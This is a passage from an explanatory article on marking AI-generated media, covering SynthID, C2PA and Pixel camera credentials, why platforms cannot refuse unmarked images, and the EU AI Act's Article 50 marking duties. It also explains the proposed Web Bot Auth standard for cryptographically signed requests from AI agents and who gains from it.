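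Companies can move this boundary by agreement. OpenAI has adopted SynthID, a mark designed by its competitor Google, for its pictures. According to Jetstream, Google and Meta agreed that Instagram would recognise and label photos and videos from the Pixel camera. These agreements are more like the slow coordination of TLS 1.3 than Facebook's private versions of the protocol.

### Why no one can refuse unmarked pictures

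No company has the power over images that Google had over certificates through Chrome. A browser that refused to display images without content credentials would hide nearly every photo on the web, including all those taken before the standard existed. Google could exempt older certificates because they expired after a few years, but old photographs stay in use indefinitely.

The purpose of the mark also makes it difficult to refuse unmarked content. Honest websites wanted certificates that Chrome would accept and could get them, but someone who makes a deceptive video wants it to have no mark and can choose a generator that doesn't add one. A platform could catch such a person only by demanding proof that genuine photos are genuine, which credentials from Pixel cameras offer. Arosha Bandara, a researcher at the Open University, told the Post that this could lead people to mistrust every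 picture until someone authenticates it.

Until then, a missing mark is only weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose that half the pictures in a feed are AI-generated, and that the platform labels a third of those and never labels a real photo. Of 200 pictures, 167 get no label, and about 67 of those are AI-generated. The missing label therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated only from 50% to 40%. If the platform labelled 67% of the AI pictures, as LinkedIn and Pinterest did in Indicator's test, the chance would still be 25%. OpenAI's checker accordingly gives no verdict when it finds no mark.

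A label can still help where it appears. Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake. Many people who share AI pictures don't want to deceive anyone and have no reason to remove the label.

### The EU's marking rules

The EU has used the law to impose a requirement that no company could. Under Article 50(2) of its AI Act, providers of generative AI systems must mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a form that software can read. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that providers must also make a means of detection available. As far as technically feasible, the marks and detectors must be effective, reliable, robust against alteration and able to work with other companies' systems.

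The duty began on 2 August 2026 for systems that reached the market on or after that date. Providers of older systems had until 2 December, under an amendment that came into force in July (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

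Article 50(4) separately requires organisations and professionals that use AI systems to visibly disclose deepfakes. The same applies to AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. People who make deepfakes for purely personal purposes are exempt, but the provider of the tool they use must still mark the file.

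Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, had signed its section on marking (European Commission, 2026). xAI was not among them, though the law applies to companies whether or not they sign. The code calls for signed metadata and an invisible watermark. It doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) considers it the only technology that fits the code's description of the metadata.

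The rules appear to have prompted some companies to act. OpenAI said it was extending its marking to text in the EU in order to comply, and Anthropic set out in August how it would mark Claude's text (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The deadline for older systems passed only in December, so it is too early to judge how well companies comply or what regulators will do if they don't.

The law has a large gap as a substitute for Chrome's refusal, because social networks that merely pass on other people's content don't have to preserve or display the marks. In its guidelines, the Commission says only that doing so is "strongly encouraged." The law therefore acts on *m*, the share of content that generators mark, and hardly at all on *k* and *d*. Suppose generators mark 60% of AI content and platforms preserve and show half of the marks, so that viewers see labels on 30% of AI content.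 Raising *m* to 95% would increase that share to 47.5%. Keeping *m* at 60% but having platforms preserve and show 95% of the marks would increase it to 57%.

A California law signed in October 2025 requires large platforms to make information about whether AI generated or altered a file "conspicuously available".

Enforcement is also slower than a browser's automatic check, because a regulator has to open a case and gather evidence. Poland's enforcement office, the first in the EU, started work on 28 October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The article also reports that common technical standards for marking and detection were still unfinished when the December deadline arrived. In the meantime, the guidelines let each provider rely on its own watermark detector if that detector works with other providers' detectors.

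Open models are harder to cover. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't extend to the marking duty, but that duty applies to complete systems, not to a model published as a component. Someone who runs an image model at home can also delete the step that adds the mark, and the developer can't restore it.

### How signed agent requests work

AI agents increasingly visit websites to look up information, compare prices or make bookings. A bot has traditionally identified itself by putting a name in its request, which any other bot can copy. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, replaces the name with a cryptographic signature:

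1. The company behind the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a directory at a standard address on its website.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software chooses which parts of the request to cover and signs them with the private key.
3. The request includes a Signature-Input header, which lists the covered parts in order, and a Signature header with the signature itself. A Signature-Agent header indicates where to find the key directory.
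4. The website, or a network provider that protects it, gets the public key and checks the signature.
5. The website decides whether to serve the page.

Steps 2 to 4 build on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing IETF standard for signing web requests. A successful check shows the website whose key signed the request, but not whether the agent will behave well, a limit that TinyFish's *Web Bot Auth Signs the Sender* emphasises. Certificates have the same limit, since a fraudulent shop can have a valid certificate for its own domain.

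### The state of the standard

Meunier (2025) of Cloudflare announced the first drafts to the IETF in May 2025. The IETF then formed a working group, which planned to submit its main specifications for approval by 30 April 2026 (Nati Elimelech's *web-bot-auth*) but missed that date. In June, the main draft was still *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a personal proposal by one engineer from Cloudflare and one from Google. The working group replaced it in August with its own version, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (IETF, 2026), which was still a draft in September, sixteen months after the first announcement.

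As with TLS 1.3, companies began using signed requests before the standard's text was final. OpenAI was an early adopter on the client side, with its ChatGPT agent. On the server side, Cloudflare checks signatures in its firewall and bot-management products, so the many websites behind its network don't each have to write their own software. Cloudflare accepts only one type of signature and recommends that each one expire after about a minute. It doesn't check the optional one-time number that would prevent someone from reusing a captured request within that minute. No one seems to have published the share of agent traffic that carries a valid signature, so the pace can't be compared with that of TLS 1.3.

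Control of both ends matters little for signed agent requests, because signatures are useful mainly on websites that the agent's developer doesn't own. Google can recognise its own agent on a Google website in other ways and hardly needs a public standard. A company could at least introduce content marks in its own generator and viewer first, but an agent that could identify itself only to its developer's websites would solve almost none of the problem.

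### Who gets to send an agent

Cloudflare comes closest to having Chrome's kind of power over agents. It could help its customers block bots that don't sign their requests, which would give developers a strong reason to adopt the standard. But it can block unsigned bots only if it can identify them as bots. An agent that controls an ordinary browser can look much like a person, and people don't sign their requests. Blocking every unsigned request would turn away human visitors, but allowing those that seem to come from people would let disguised agents through. A rule against unsigned bots would put the most pressure on developers who are already honest about what their agents are.

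Critics can also object that signing favours large companies. Employees of Cloudflare and Google wrote the June draft, and an Amazon employee co-wrote a related one. Anyone can create and publish a key, and free software exists for doing so, but a valid signature only shows who sent the request. A website may let in an agent from a company it knows, such as OpenAI or Google, and still have no reason to trust one from an unknown start-up.

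The related IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026) might reduce this disadvantage. It defines a public card on which a developer can state an agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. A website could then admit a small developer's agent on trial and check whether it keeps to the stated rate. But most site owners won't study these cards themselves. They will probably leave the choice to their network provider, whose default settings would then determine which small developers' agents can reach a large part of the web.

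The EU's marking rules don't provide the missing pressure to sign agents' web requests. The Commission's guidelines exclude these requests because people don't normally see them. An agent that talks to a person must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting, but an agent that only loads web pages has no such duty under Article 50.
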